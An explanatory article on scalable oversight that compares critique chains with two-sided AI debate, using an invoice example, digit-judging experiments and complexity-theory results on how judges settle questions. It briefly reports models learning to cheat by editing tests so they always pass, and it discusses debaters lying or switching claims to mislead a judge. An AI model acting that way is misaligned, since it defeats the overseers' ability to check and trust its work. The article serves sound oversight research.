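# Chains of critiques and two-sided AI debate: which gives a judge the better decision

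## Two ways to help a judge check an answer

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. The supervisor, either a person or a weaker AI model, may have to accept or reject an answer that it could neither have produced nor verified alone. Two methods use other AI models to help. In a critique chain, a model criticises the answer, then a model criticises that critique, and so on for as many rounds as the designer wants. The supervisor decides at the end. In a debate, two agents with opposed rewards take turns arguing before the supervisor, who picks the winner.

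The judge is the person or model that reads the exchange and gives the final verdict. The proposer is the agent that gives the answer, and a critic is an agent that looks for flaws in that answer or in another critique. Both methods produce a series of objections and counter-objections, so their transcripts can look much alike. No known experiment tests the two methods against each other on the same answers, so any comparison has to rest on theory and on experiments that vary one feature at a time.

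### Why a judge needs help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, sorts tasks by whether a human supervisor can perform or judge them. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is right, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle.

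*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a present-day example. An AI agent receives a question in quantitative social science and returns a finished paper with its code, having made many choices that nobody specified. It might have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and written up the most surprising one, which would make a chance result look like a discovery. Even an expert would find the full output very difficult to judge directly.

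A judge can have more answers to check than time to check them, even when each one is easy enough to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), the Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code now looks for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo.

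A small error can also undermine a long piece of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three the next day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and therefore a construction that the other two used.

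Critics can help because checking one alleged error usually takes far less work than checking a whole answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that a human reader may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, but can often check whether a particular step follows from the one before it once a critic has alleged an error there. Similarly, a judge needs only a short excerpt of the answer to confirm a counterexample or a failing test. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if its critics found no error. In some subjects, such as matters of taste, there are no short proofs of error.

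### What the verdict is for

A verdict can serve as advice to someone deciding whether to act on an AI model's answer. The harm from a mistaken verdict is then limited to the harm from that one mistaken action.

It can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train AI assistants, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the assistant to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process trains models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

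The judge's two possible mistakes also do unequal harm in training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The model can also apply a bad lesson elsewhere. Models trained on slightly misconfigured software tasks often learn to cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass, and Li and colleagues point to cases in which such models later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

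Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. After training, the system can simply state its answer without a debate. The researchers also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the training debates, since people do not have time to judge them all. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model would not need to be as capable as the debaters.

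### An invoice with an error in it

An example small enough to check by hand makes the methods easier to compare. A supplier's terms are $25 a unit, 10% off orders of 40 units or more, 5% tax on the discounted price, and $60 for shipping. A customer orders 40 units, and an AI model works out the bill.

| Line | The model's answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units at $25 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
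| After the 10% discount | $900 | $900 |
| Tax at 5% | $50 | $45 |
| Shipping | $60 | $60 |
| Total | $1,010 | $1,005 |

The model calculated the tax on the full $1,000 instead of the discounted $900, so the total is $5 too high. Anyone with the terms and a minute to spare can find this error. The invoice stands in for work where the judge doesn't have enough time to find the error or wouldn't know where to look, such as a proof, a large change to a program, or the social science paper.

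### How a critique chain runs

In a short chain about the invoice, the proposer answers $1,010. The first critique falsely objects that the discount starts at 50 units, so an order for 40 should get none. A second critique correctly replies that the discount starts at 40 units. The chain ends there, and the judge has to decide whether to accept $1,010, although nobody has mentioned the tax.

The idea behind chains of critiques goes back to Irving and colleagues, who considered training a system both to give answers and to point out flaws in them. They saw that a person may find it too hard to judge whether an alleged flaw is real. The critique can also be flawed, so it needs a second critique, which can be flawed too, and so on.

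A few years later, OpenAI researchers tested the first step of the chain. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. The researchers acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a sound critique of a poor one. A natural remedy is to criticise the critique, and they proposed training "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step. Their appendix describes a further level, in which models criticise critiques and people assess only the critiques of critiques.

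Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, turned the proposal into a definite procedure with numbered levels: a response to the question, a critique, a critique of critiques, and higher orders after that. They hypothesize that each level is easier than the one below it, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's report without redoing the work. Unlike the critics in the invoice chain, each of their critics compares two outputs from the level below, with all the earlier material in view, and then gives its own answer to the original question. Such a critic would have to work out a total for the invoice and might notice the tax in the process, whereas a critic who only corrects the claim about 50 units doesn't need to work out the total.

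Critiques of critiques are already used in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on a model that writes mathematical proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could get full reward by guessing the right score while inventing problems. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the alleged problems are real and whether they justify the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. They found this check easier than finding the problems. Li and colleagues describe the scheme as debate-like, although no model in it tries to beat an opponent before a judge. Researchers distinguish the two methods rather loosely.

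### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues called debate the "natural limit" of the series of flaws, flaws of flaws and so on. In their basic version, both agents see the question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. The judge reads everything and decides who wins, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

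In the paper's example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might feel certain after any of these statements and be wrong, so the debate ends only when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The agents also follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. Alice would lose if she switched her proposal from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

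The proposal assumes that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues offered a mathematical analogy for what longer debates could achieve, but they treated this assumption as something to test in each setting.

In a debate about the invoice, the proposer defends $1,010 and its opponent might defend $1,005. The opponent gains only if the proposer loses, so it has a good reason to bring up the tax, since the proposer can't honestly defend $50 as 5% of $900. But the opponent might not find the tax error. A careless opponent could claim that the discount starts at 50 units, and the proposer would correctly answer that it starts at 40, which would make the transcript identical to the critique chain.

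Experimenters have changed the rules of debate in ways that affect how to interpret their results. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one always argued for the wrong answer. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and argued over a question about it. They wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns, while the judge updated its probabilities each round and incurred a small penalty for continuing. Elasky and colleagues instead let a proposer choose its own answer and a critic agree or disagree with it. Both agents could win, so this game is not zero-sum and is a debate only in a looser sense.

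### Consultancy, the baseline

In consultancy, one agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, so researchers can compare it with debate to find out what an opponent adds. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in which the judge questions a single expert, assigned to defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a capable expert argues for something false and the judge cannot see the evidence.

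Outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in the same position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. In the invoice example, the judge would hear only the proposer's case for $1,010 and would learn about the tax only by asking the right question.

Assigning the expert a wrong answer half the time may make consultancy look worse than it is, since a model might never have chosen to defend that answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared their debates with open consultancy, where the proposer argues for the answer it actually reached. A large advantage over consultants with assigned answers is weaker evidence for debate than the same advantage over open consultancy.

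### Two tests for comparing them

One test is whether a method lets the judge reach a sound verdict with less knowledge or time than checking the answer directly would take. In the invoice chain, the last dispute is whether the discount starts at 40 or 50 units, which the judge can settle by looking at the terms. But the judge has to rule on the total, including tax that the dispute doesn't address. The easy final question therefore helps little, because the judge can answer it correctly and still approve the wrong bill.

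The other test is whether the protocol favours whoever tells the truth. When the verdict is advice, this affects whom the judge believes. In training, it also determines which habits the models acquire, because they learn to seek the judge's approval. The invoice chain gives a mixed result. The critic who invented a 50-unit threshold deservedly loses to the critic who corrected it, but the proposer also comes out ahead, even though its tax figure is still wrong.

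## When a critique of a critique is a debate, and when it is not

A critique of a critique usually defends the answer. Suppose the proposer bills the customer $1,010 and a critic objects that the tax should be $45. The second critique is that $50 is right because the supplier charges tax on the full $1,000. The third is that the supplier's terms apply the tax to the discounted price. If the answer is level 0 and these critiques are levels 1 to 3, levels 1 and 3 attack the answer and level 2 defends it. The same four statements make up a debate if the proposer makes the even-level ones and an opponent makes the odd-level ones.

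Michael and colleagues call their debate format "similar to a fixed point of self-critique", in which a model criticises its own answer, then its own critique, and so on. A fixed point is where repeating an operation stops changing the result, which here would mean that one more critique no longer changes the judge's mind. A chain with a preset number of levels can end well before that. In the tax dispute, a judge who stopped at level 2 might accept $1,010, and one who read level 3 would reject it. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, a check that would work for either method. If each new statement still reverses the judge's view at the end, the exchange has not settled the question.

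Attack and defence alternate only while each critic disagrees with the statement just before. A level-2 critic could instead endorse the objection about the tax, which would be a second attack on the answer. Or it could reject a false objection about the discount but add that the tax is wrong anyway, which attacks both the critique and the answer. In a debate with fixed sides, the pattern holds because the proposer speaks at every even turn and has to defend the answer of $1,010. In a chain of critiques, it holds only if the critics' instructions or findings happen to produce it.

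### Who writes each level

The number of models does not distinguish a critique chain from a debate, since a single model can write everything in either. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for both debaters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to critique because they expected the critic to be able to detect any mistake that the answering model could detect.

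Irving and colleagues also considered showing each debater the other's activations, the intermediate values that a neural network computes before its output. The two agents would in effect become one agent competing against itself. The researchers thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

A more important difference is whether the writer of one level has a stake in an earlier one. In a debate about the invoice, the proposer writes level 2 and loses if $1,010 turns out to be wrong. A fresh critic writing level 2 has no such stake and can concede that the tax is too high.

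A debate can also have a new critic at each level. In one variant that Irving and colleagues describe, a new pair of agents speaks at each step, and the judge decides which member of each pair did better. An agent at step 7 then has no reason to defend a false statement that an ally made at step 2. But the judge has to assess individual statements in the middle of the argument, which can be harder than picking the overall winner. An amateur can often tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. If every agent on one side receives the same score, the variant becomes an ordinary two-sided debate again. The designer of a chain with new critics therefore has to decide how to score each one.

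### Holding a speaker to a position

Debaters usually have to keep the position they start with, whereas critics in a chain often have no position to keep. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater an answer. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic decided whether it agreed with the proposer before either made a speech, and neither could switch positions during the round.

Irving and colleagues measured how much such a commitment helps in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the digit, but the judge saw only six pixels, which the agents took turns revealing, three each. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One agent always argued for the true digit, and the other always tried to make the judge choose wrongly. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest agent could choose pixels that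 made a 4 look like a 9.

With commitment, the liar named a false digit before either agent revealed a pixel, and the judge decided only which of the two named digits fitted better. Without commitment, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. The liar could start by steering the judge towards a 9 and switch to an 8 if the honest agent's pixels ruled out the 9. The researchers also ran both versions with four pixels.

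| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change its claim | Honest side wins, liar cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar lost more often when it had to commit to a lie in advance because it could no longer adapt, while the honest agent knew which digit to rule out. A poor choice of lie does not explain the losses, since the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

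Moving last also helped the honest side less when the liar had committed to a claim. In six-pixel games where the liar could change its claim, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Against a committed liar, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. The advantage of moving last matters for critique chains because some critic always moves last.

The size of the effect may not carry over to written arguments. The agents were search programs that could test moves against the judge itself, and all the evidence they presented was genuine. They could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest agent could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. No known experiment repeats the comparison with written critiques.

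An invoice also shows that it matters what a speaker commits to, because a total, unlike a digit, rests on several lines of working. A proposer committed only to $1,010 could first claim that the tax applies to the full price and then, after a critic quotes the terms, claim that the extra $5 is a handling charge. A proposer committed to every line of the bill could not switch explanations this way. A critique chain could impose the same rule by requiring full working with the answer and refusing any later defence that relies on different working.

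### Answering the last statement or raising something new

In the strictest kind of chain, each critique may address only the statement before it, so after one false objection about the discount, no later critic can discuss the tax. A looser chain would let any critic return to the original answer.

Debates differ in the same way. Michael and colleagues let each debater write up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotations from the story, and introduce a new quotation at any turn. In a format like that, an opponent who lost the argument about the discount could raise the tax next.

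The original proposal was stricter, since an agent that changes its line of argument loses. An opponent who opened with the false claim about the discount and then turned to the tax would lose, even though the tax objection is correct. This rule makes sense only if both agents begin with their best arguments, which Irving and colleagues assumed training would produce. With weaker agents, a wrong answer can win.

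But an opponent in this kind of debate needs only one good objection. Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave an opponent's argument unanswered, but Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to lose if any one of their arguments was flawed. The opponent can ignore the three correct lines of the invoice and win by showing that the tax is wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges may find this unintuitive. If a debater makes one moving argument and one misleading one, a judge may go on believing the first after the opponent has exposed the second.

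### Three meanings of "one-sided"

A critique chain might be one-sided because the same model writes every level, because its critics only look for faults, or because no critic gains when another loses. Saunders and colleagues' system was one-sided in all three ways. One model wrote both the answers and the critiques, it had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and it learned by imitating human-written critiques, not by competing with another critic.

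These features don't have to go together. When a model debates a copy of itself, one model writes both sides, yet each copy gains when the other loses. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' work may endorse the proposer's answer, so it does more than look for faults. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for disagreement without a contest. It aims to reduce a complicated disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, instead of relying on adversarial persuasion. In the invoice example, the two sides would agree on the price, discount and shipping, and ask the judge only whether the tax applies before or after the discount.

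Each kind of one-sidedness has its own remedy. If one model writes every level of critique, it may have the same blind spots throughout, and a second model might help. If critics can only find faults, they will object even to a correct bill of $1,005, so an objection gives the judge little evidence of an error. Saunders and colleagues addressed this by having their model estimate separately whether an answer contained any flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. Opposed rewards are meant to give a critic a reason to press its objection after a plausible but false reply, which neither a second model nor these estimates would do.

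### The protocol of Wen and colleagues

The "recursive self-critiquing" of Wen and colleagues differs from both the invoice chain and a debate because every critic compares two pieces of work. The procedure starts with two independent responses to a question, which a first-level critic compares:

C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)

Here Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the responses, T¹ is the critic's reasoning and A¹ is its answer. A second first-level critic does the same with the same two responses. A second-level critic then reads both critiques as well:

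C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²)

Higher levels continue in the same way.

For the invoice, one response might give $1,010 and the other, which forgot the discount, $1,110. One critic prefers $1,010. The other rejects both and works out $1,005. The second-level critic reads both responses and both critiques, then gives a total. If it sides with the critic who found $1,005, it overturns both responses, and if it sides with the other critic, it upholds the $1,010 response. The levels no longer alternate between attack at odd levels and defense at even ones, because there is no single answer to attack or defend.

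The protocol is loosely a tree of comparisons, but a stack of pairs is a better picture because the branches share their inputs. Wen and colleagues count each response or critique as roughly one unit of effort, so one first-level critique requires 3 units in total, a second-level critique 5 and a third-level critique 7, or 2n + 1 for level n. If every critic had its own separate pair to compare, the totals would be 3, 7 and 15, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

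The protocol's structure is only partly like that of debate. Wen and colleagues compare the two because the protocol searches "depth-first", meaning that it pursues one branch of a problem before exploring others. But a debate that follows one line of argument can narrow to a single line of the invoice, while in their protocol every critic has to answer the whole question again, and a third-level critic has to read six earlier pieces of work. A critic may concentrate on the tax, but the procedure doesn't require it.

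The protocol also makes the last critic the judge, because that critic's answer is the verdict, whereas debate separates the two roles. When people oversaw AI models in the experiments, the models wrote the responses and lower-level critiques, and a person compared the final pair and gave an answer. A debate judge may ask questions, as Michael and colleagues' judges did, but does not have to produce a competing solution.

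### Whether the judge must pick a side

Wen and colleagues say the key difference between their method and debate is that critique "does not assume a zero-sum game". They explain that the judge can reject both sides and decide independently, or accept an answer that both sides share. But whether a game is zero-sum depends on the debaters' rewards, not on the judge's choices, so either kind of game can include or omit the option to reject both answers.

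In the debates of Michael and colleagues, each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. If the judge is undecided, each debater scores −1, for a total of −2. If the judge is 90% sure of one answer, the scores are about −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of about −3.47. When one debater's score rises, the other's falls, but the total varies, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. The judge can express doubt by giving each of the two answers a probability near 50%, but can't report that both are wrong. This restriction is reasonable because the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer for every question.

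The original proposal is a zero-sum game in which the judge has to name a winner but does not have to believe the winner's first answer. Irving and colleagues let both agents give the same answer, so the judge can accept a consensus. An agent may also argue that nobody can settle the question, and the judge should reward it if the argument succeeds. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to show that one is clearly better. They also suggested telling judges to punish an agent whose opponent exposes it as misleading, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

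Elasky and colleagues drop both restrictions. Both agents can win, and the judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct. If the proposer bills $1,010 and the critic wrongly insists on $1,000, the judge can reject the bill without accepting the critic's figure.

Other debates do fit the contrast that Wen and colleagues draw. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue for opposite answers before an AI judge, which had to choose one. In their main version, the researchers assigned the answers. In another, which they call open debate, one debater defended the answer its underlying model would have chosen on its own, and its opponent had to defend the alternative even when the first debater was right.

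The claimed difference therefore separates Wen and colleagues' method from some debates, including those of Kenton and colleagues and of Michael and colleagues, but not from debate in general. Permission to reject both sides also helps only if the critic can tell when both are wrong. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests with AI critics, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer in only 1.1% of cases where both responses were wrong. They had prompted the first-level critic to identify which person's answer was correct, which may have contributed to this result. Their guidelines for human critics explicitly allowed disagreement with both.

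A firmer difference is that no critic in Wen and colleagues' protocol gains when another critic loses. The table compares the protocols on this and the other features.

| Protocol | Who speaks | Must speakers keep a position? | Can they raise new points? | Does one gain from the other's defeat? | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict critique chain | One model or several | No | No | Only if the designer rewards it | Whether to accept the answer |
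| Critiques of summaries, Saunders and colleagues | One model answers and critiques | No | Yes | No | How good the answer is |
| Recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues | Two responses, then two critics a level | No | Yes | No | Its own answer, as the last critic |
| Original debate, Irving and colleagues | Two agents, possibly copies of one model | Yes | Changing the line of argument loses | Yes, zero-sum | Which agent won |
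| Debate over a story, Michael and colleagues | Two people or two AI debaters | Yes, an assigned one | Yes | Yes, though not strictly zero-sum | How probable each of two answers is |
| Assigned and open debate, Kenton and colleagues | Two AI debaters | Yes; in open debate one side reflects the model's own choice | Yes | They compete, but without training | Which of two answers is right |
| Proposer-critic debate, Elasky and colleagues | A proposer and a critic | Yes, one they choose | Yes | Not necessarily; both can win | Whether the proposer's answer is right |
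| Open consultancy, Elasky and colleagues | One proposer | Yes, one it chooses | Yes | No opponent | Whether the proposer's answer is right |

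## Why opposed aims make extra turns worth having

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems need, the value of extra turns depends on whether the speakers have opposed aims. If every speaker wants the judge to accept the same answer, a long exchange lets the judge settle no more kinds of question than one long statement would. But when each speaker gains by defeating the one before, each extra turn can let the judge settle harder questions, provided that certain problems are as hard as most theorists believe.

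### What a judge can check alone

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as the square or the cube. For a question of size 50, a method whose steps grow as the square takes about 2,500 steps, while one whose steps double with each unit of size takes about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰). P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time.

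NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time. Suppose a supplier wants to know whether some of a customer's 40 payments add up to exactly $1,005. There are about a trillion possible selections, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time method H that outputs yes or no. A judge working alone on a question q computes H(q), which covers the problems in P. If a model first supplies a statement x, the judge can settle any question of the form

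∃x H(q, x)

which reads "there is a statement x that makes the judge say yes". These are the problems in NP. In the payments example, x is the list of payments. Saunders and colleagues place ordinary training on human approval at this level, because the model has to find a good answer and people only have to check it.

### Adding an opponent

In a debate of two statements, Alice chooses x to make the judge say yes, and Bob then chooses y to make the judge say no. Alice can be sure of winning only if

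∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes". Her statement has to survive every possible objection, including ones the judge would never have thought of. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂P. A third turn adds another ∃ and leads to the third level, and so on.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves.

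| Statements before the verdict | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two, from opposed agents | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n, from opposed agents in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP |
| Polynomially many, from opposed agents in turn | The same, with more turns for larger questions | PSPACE |

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that Chandra and colleagues studied arguments of this kind in 1981, before AI debate, using different terms.

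### Halving a disputed total

A proposer claims that 16 orders come to $13,600. Order 11 is the earlier invoice for $1,010, which should be $1,005, so the true total is $13,595. The judge has time to check only one invoice. At each turn, the proposer splits the disputed amount into two parts, and the opponent picks the part it thinks is wrong.

| Turn | Proposer's figures | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|
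| 1 | Orders 1–8: $6,200; orders 9–16: $7,400 | Orders 9–16 |
| 2 | Orders 9–12: $3,510; orders 13–16: $3,890 | Orders 9–12 |
| 3 | Orders 9–10: $1,700; orders 11–12: $1,810 | Orders 11–12 |
| 4 | Order 11: $1,010; order 12: $800 | Order 11 |

The judge confirms that each pair of figures adds up to the amount in dispute, then checks the bill for order 11 and rules against the proposer.

The proposer could not have avoided a false subtotal by splitting the total differently, because when two subtotals add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false. If the proposer had moved the extra $5 into orders 1–8, the opponent would have examined those orders instead. With a correct total, an honest proposer could give correct figures at every turn, and any path the opponent chose would end at a correct bill.

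Doubling the number of orders adds only one turn. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ numbers, but about 100 halvings narrow them to one, which the judge tests. The proposer still has to know the count, which would take about 2⁵⁰ steps by the fastest method the researchers cite.

### One path instead of the whole tree

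The 16 bills sit at the ends of a tree, with the grand total at its root. A full review has to check every bill, because any of them might be wrong. In a debate, the judge can check just one, because the opponent picks the branch where it expects the proposer to be wrong. If the proposer's figures are correct even there, the judge has some reason to trust the other branches.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good. They say an argument that seems to be one long sequence can be structured the same way. The proposer states what the first half establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to examine.

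The value of this evidence depends on how well the opponent chooses. An opponent who picked halves at random would have a 1-in-2 chance of picking the half with the wrong subtotal at each of the four turns, and so a 1-in-16 chance of reaching order 11. The judge would have the same chance of finding the error by checking one bill at random.

### The proof for PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer, in a debate with polynomially many statements. The proof is short because it starts from a textbook result: every problem in PSPACE has the form

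∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

with H running in polynomial time and the number of statements growing polynomially.

The textbook result holds because the debaters can keep halving the part of a computation they disagree about. A program with little memory may run for exponentially many steps, but its state at any moment is short enough to write down. Suppose Alice claims that the program reaches "yes" within 2ᵐ steps. She gives its state halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The number of rounds stays polynomial because a program with s bits of memory has only about 2ˢ possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one.

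The rest of the proof assigns the ∃ statements to Alice and the ∀ statements to Bob. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the whole formula is true, so if both play optimally, the judge learns the right answer from who wins.

### When every speaker wants the same verdict

Suppose a critique chain has three levels, and the writer of each one wants the judge to accept the answer. They can succeed whenever

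∃x ∃y ∃z H(q, x, y, z)

But one model could write all three statements as a single message w, so this is the same as ∃w H(q, w). The combined message still has polynomial length, even with polynomially many levels, so the chain settles only problems in NP, as a single statement would.

In the example of the 16 orders, an opponent who secretly wanted the judge to accept the total would first dispute orders 1–8, where every figure is correct. The exchange would then end at a correct bill, and the judge would approve a wrong total. A judge who knew that the speakers shared an aim would have to demand a complete proof, which here means all 16 bills.

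A similar collapse happens when every critic attacks the answer. The form ∃x ∀y ∀z describes an answer followed by two objections, which a single critic could combine into one. Such a chain stays at the second level of the hierarchy however long it gets.

The collapse concerns which problems a reliable judge could settle in principle. In practice, a model's first proof may have gaps, and later levels with the same aim may fill them. But a single well-written proof would have helped the judge just as much.

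*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong in training without an opponent. Two agents face the same yes-or-no question in every round and learn only the judge's verdict. The first agent, the proposer, picks an answer and one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the second agent replies. With the other, the verdict depends on the reply. Neither agent knows which argument is which.

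The proposer starts at random and changes its choice only after a loss. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the second agent always backs the proposer, the judge approves this wrong answer in every round and the proposer never changes it, so the pair makes at least 25 mistakes on average over 100 rounds. If the second agent always argues against the proposer, the average is at most 1.5.

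### How a chain can regain the alternation

A chain with a new critic at every level can be as powerful as a debate if each critic is rewarded for defeating the statement below it and the judge scores that critic only after the next one has replied.

Suppose the judge can tell whether a second critique z refutes a first critique y, and write this check as R(q, x, y, z). The critique y stands if no z refutes it. The answer x stands if every y has some z that refutes it. An answer that stands therefore exists when

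∃x ∀y ∃z R(q, x, y, z)

which is the form of a three-turn debate. The critics don't have to belong to fixed teams, because their rewards already set each one against the critic before it.

Saunders and colleagues arrive at the same hierarchy by considering critiques. In their account, a typical second-level problem is to decide whether there is an answer with no critique that people would recognise as valid. They also relate the hierarchy to recursive reward modelling, in which people use already trained models to help them evaluate the next one. They argue that n steps of this method correspond to the same level as an n-step debate. They place iterative refinement, where people improve the answer themselves, only at the level of P.

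The timing of the score matters because a critic rewarded immediately needs only a critique that looks right to an unaided judge. In the invoice chain, the critic who falsely claimed that the discount starts at 50 units could be rewarded before anyone quoted the supplier's terms, and the correction would come too late to discourage the false claim. Nobody answers the last critic, so the judge must be able to check that critic's statement without help.

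### What these results assume

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result requires Bob to find which of Alice's smaller claims is false, which may take far more computation than Alice needed to produce the claims. Experiments are needed to show whether real models play well enough.

The proof also assumes the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. In the halving example, a judge who misread the bill for order 11 would give the wrong verdict even if both agents played perfectly.

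Nobody has proved that the classes in the table are different. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could settle all of these questions without debaters. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but they could be wrong, as confident beliefs about hard problems sometimes are. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, according to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). The hypothesis was that one standard NP problem needs exponential time. Refuting it leaves P versus NP open, since a method can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial.

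Irving and colleagues did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues doubt that computing power is the right comparison, because they think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from learned facts and patterns than from solving the hardest computational problems. A debater with that advantage would know where the errors in real invoices usually are, which could be enough to choose the right half.

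### Making honesty affordable

In the original model, an honest debater may need an exponential amount of computation, as in the prime-counting example. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest side with realistic resources can beat a liar with unlimited ones. If a calculation takes T steps, the honest side needs about T log T steps, only slightly more than the calculation itself. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the calculation is.

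The basic protocol is the halving debate, but with the state of a program instead of a subtotal. In a second version, which uses cross-examination, the proposer writes out the whole calculation, the opponent names one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The judge can also question fresh copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the exchange, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

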